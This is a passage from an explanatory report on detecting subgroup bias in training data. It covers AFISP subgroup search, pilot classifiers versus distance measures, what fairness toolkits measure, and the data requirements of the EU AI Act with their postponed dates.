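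None of the 13 descriptions uses age or sex, although both were among the 91 characteristics. Nine combine two characteristics, so checking one at a time would have missed those combinations. Subbaswamy and colleagues then retrained the model with more patients from the subgroup with the lowest AUC, and the AUC rose for both that subgroup and patients overall. More data does not always help a subgroup, but retraining this way tests directly whether it does.

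AFISP lets the user choose the performance metric, and Subbaswamy and colleagues chose AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients. An analyst who cares about false positives should also compare the FPRs of the subgroups AFISP finds. A search through many subgroups will turn up some on which the model did badly only by chance, so the analyst should confirm the worst ones on new data.

### When a pilot model makes a distance unnecessary

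Measuring a distance between subgroups before training often saves no effort. A class-conditional discrepancy requires recorded outcomes, and anyone who has outcomes and features for a few thousand people can train a logistic regression in seconds. A helper model that predicts the subgroup takes just as long to train as one that predicts the outcome. Latent class analysis takes longer, because the analyst has to fit it repeatedly to choose the number of classes.

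The pilot is also a more direct test, because it gives each subgroup's FPR at a stated threshold and shows which subgroup's is higher, while a distance does neither. If the outcomes are recorded, the features and threshold are settled, and each subgroup has enough cases with a negative outcome, there is little reason to compute a distance as well.

A distance is still useful in three situations. A statistics office that publishes features without outcomes can't train a pilot classifier because it has no outcomes to train on. A data owner who doesn't know what classifiers others will build may want an upper bound that holds for all of them, which no single pilot can provide. For images, where training is expensive, distances in an existing model's features may show where more data would help, as Alloula and colleagues found.

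A pilot can mislead if the final model is very different. In the Adult data, for example, removing all women from the training data widened the TPR gap more for Ceccon and colleagues' random forest than for their logistic regression. One alternative is to stop the final model's training early and measure the gap then. Biderman and colleagues report that partly trained models were better than smaller, fully trained ones at predicting which texts a language model would memorise. Whether this also works for error gaps is unknown. The gap measured in a pilot is itself a predictor, so it should be tested in the same way as any distance between subgroups.

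### What common toolkits measure

Fairness toolkits cover the first two steps well but barely cover the third. Oldfield and colleagues' FairPrep, which extends the widely used toolkit AIF360, calculates seven metrics before training. Two count the positive and negative labels, and three compare base rates between subgroups as shares, ratios or differences. Another, "consistency", measures how often people with similar features have the same label. The last, "empirical difference", compares a chosen metric between the privileged and unprivileged groups. None of these metrics, nor any of the AWS metrics, measures the distance between the subgroups' features.

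Ruining the data can also produce a good score on such metrics. Learned Fair Representations, a method that Oldfield and colleagues tested, rewrites a dataset to hide subgroup membership. On German credit records, it labelled all 1,000 applicants as good risks. The ratio of positive labels between subgroups became a perfect 1 and consistency reached its maximum, but with no negatives left, nobody could calculate a false positive rate from the altered labels. On COMPAS, the same method cut the number of positive labels from 2,795 to 161. An analyst who checks the label counts first will notice such changes.

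### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 10 of the AI Act sets data requirements for high-risk systems trained on data. In the European Commission's consolidated text, developers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases, and identify gaps in the data. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must also suit the people and setting in which the system will be used. The chest X-ray results likewise suggest measuring in that setting.

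The article specifies no metric and sets no limit on a discrepancy or an error gap. A developer could report a distance between subgroups as part of the required examination, but that number alone would not reveal wrong labels or missing groups.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 10 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

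The same regulation added Article 4a, which already applies and affects every step of the screening. Developers need to know who belongs to each subgroup to compare them, but EU law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. Article 4a allows developers to process such data to detect and correct bias only where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do. They must protect the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Age and sex are not in the restricted categories, so comparisons like the clinic's don't depend on this exception.

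Standards may eventually give more guidance on how to measure bias. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN, lists a draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, for November 2026. The standard is to define measures and requirements for bias in both the data and the finished model.
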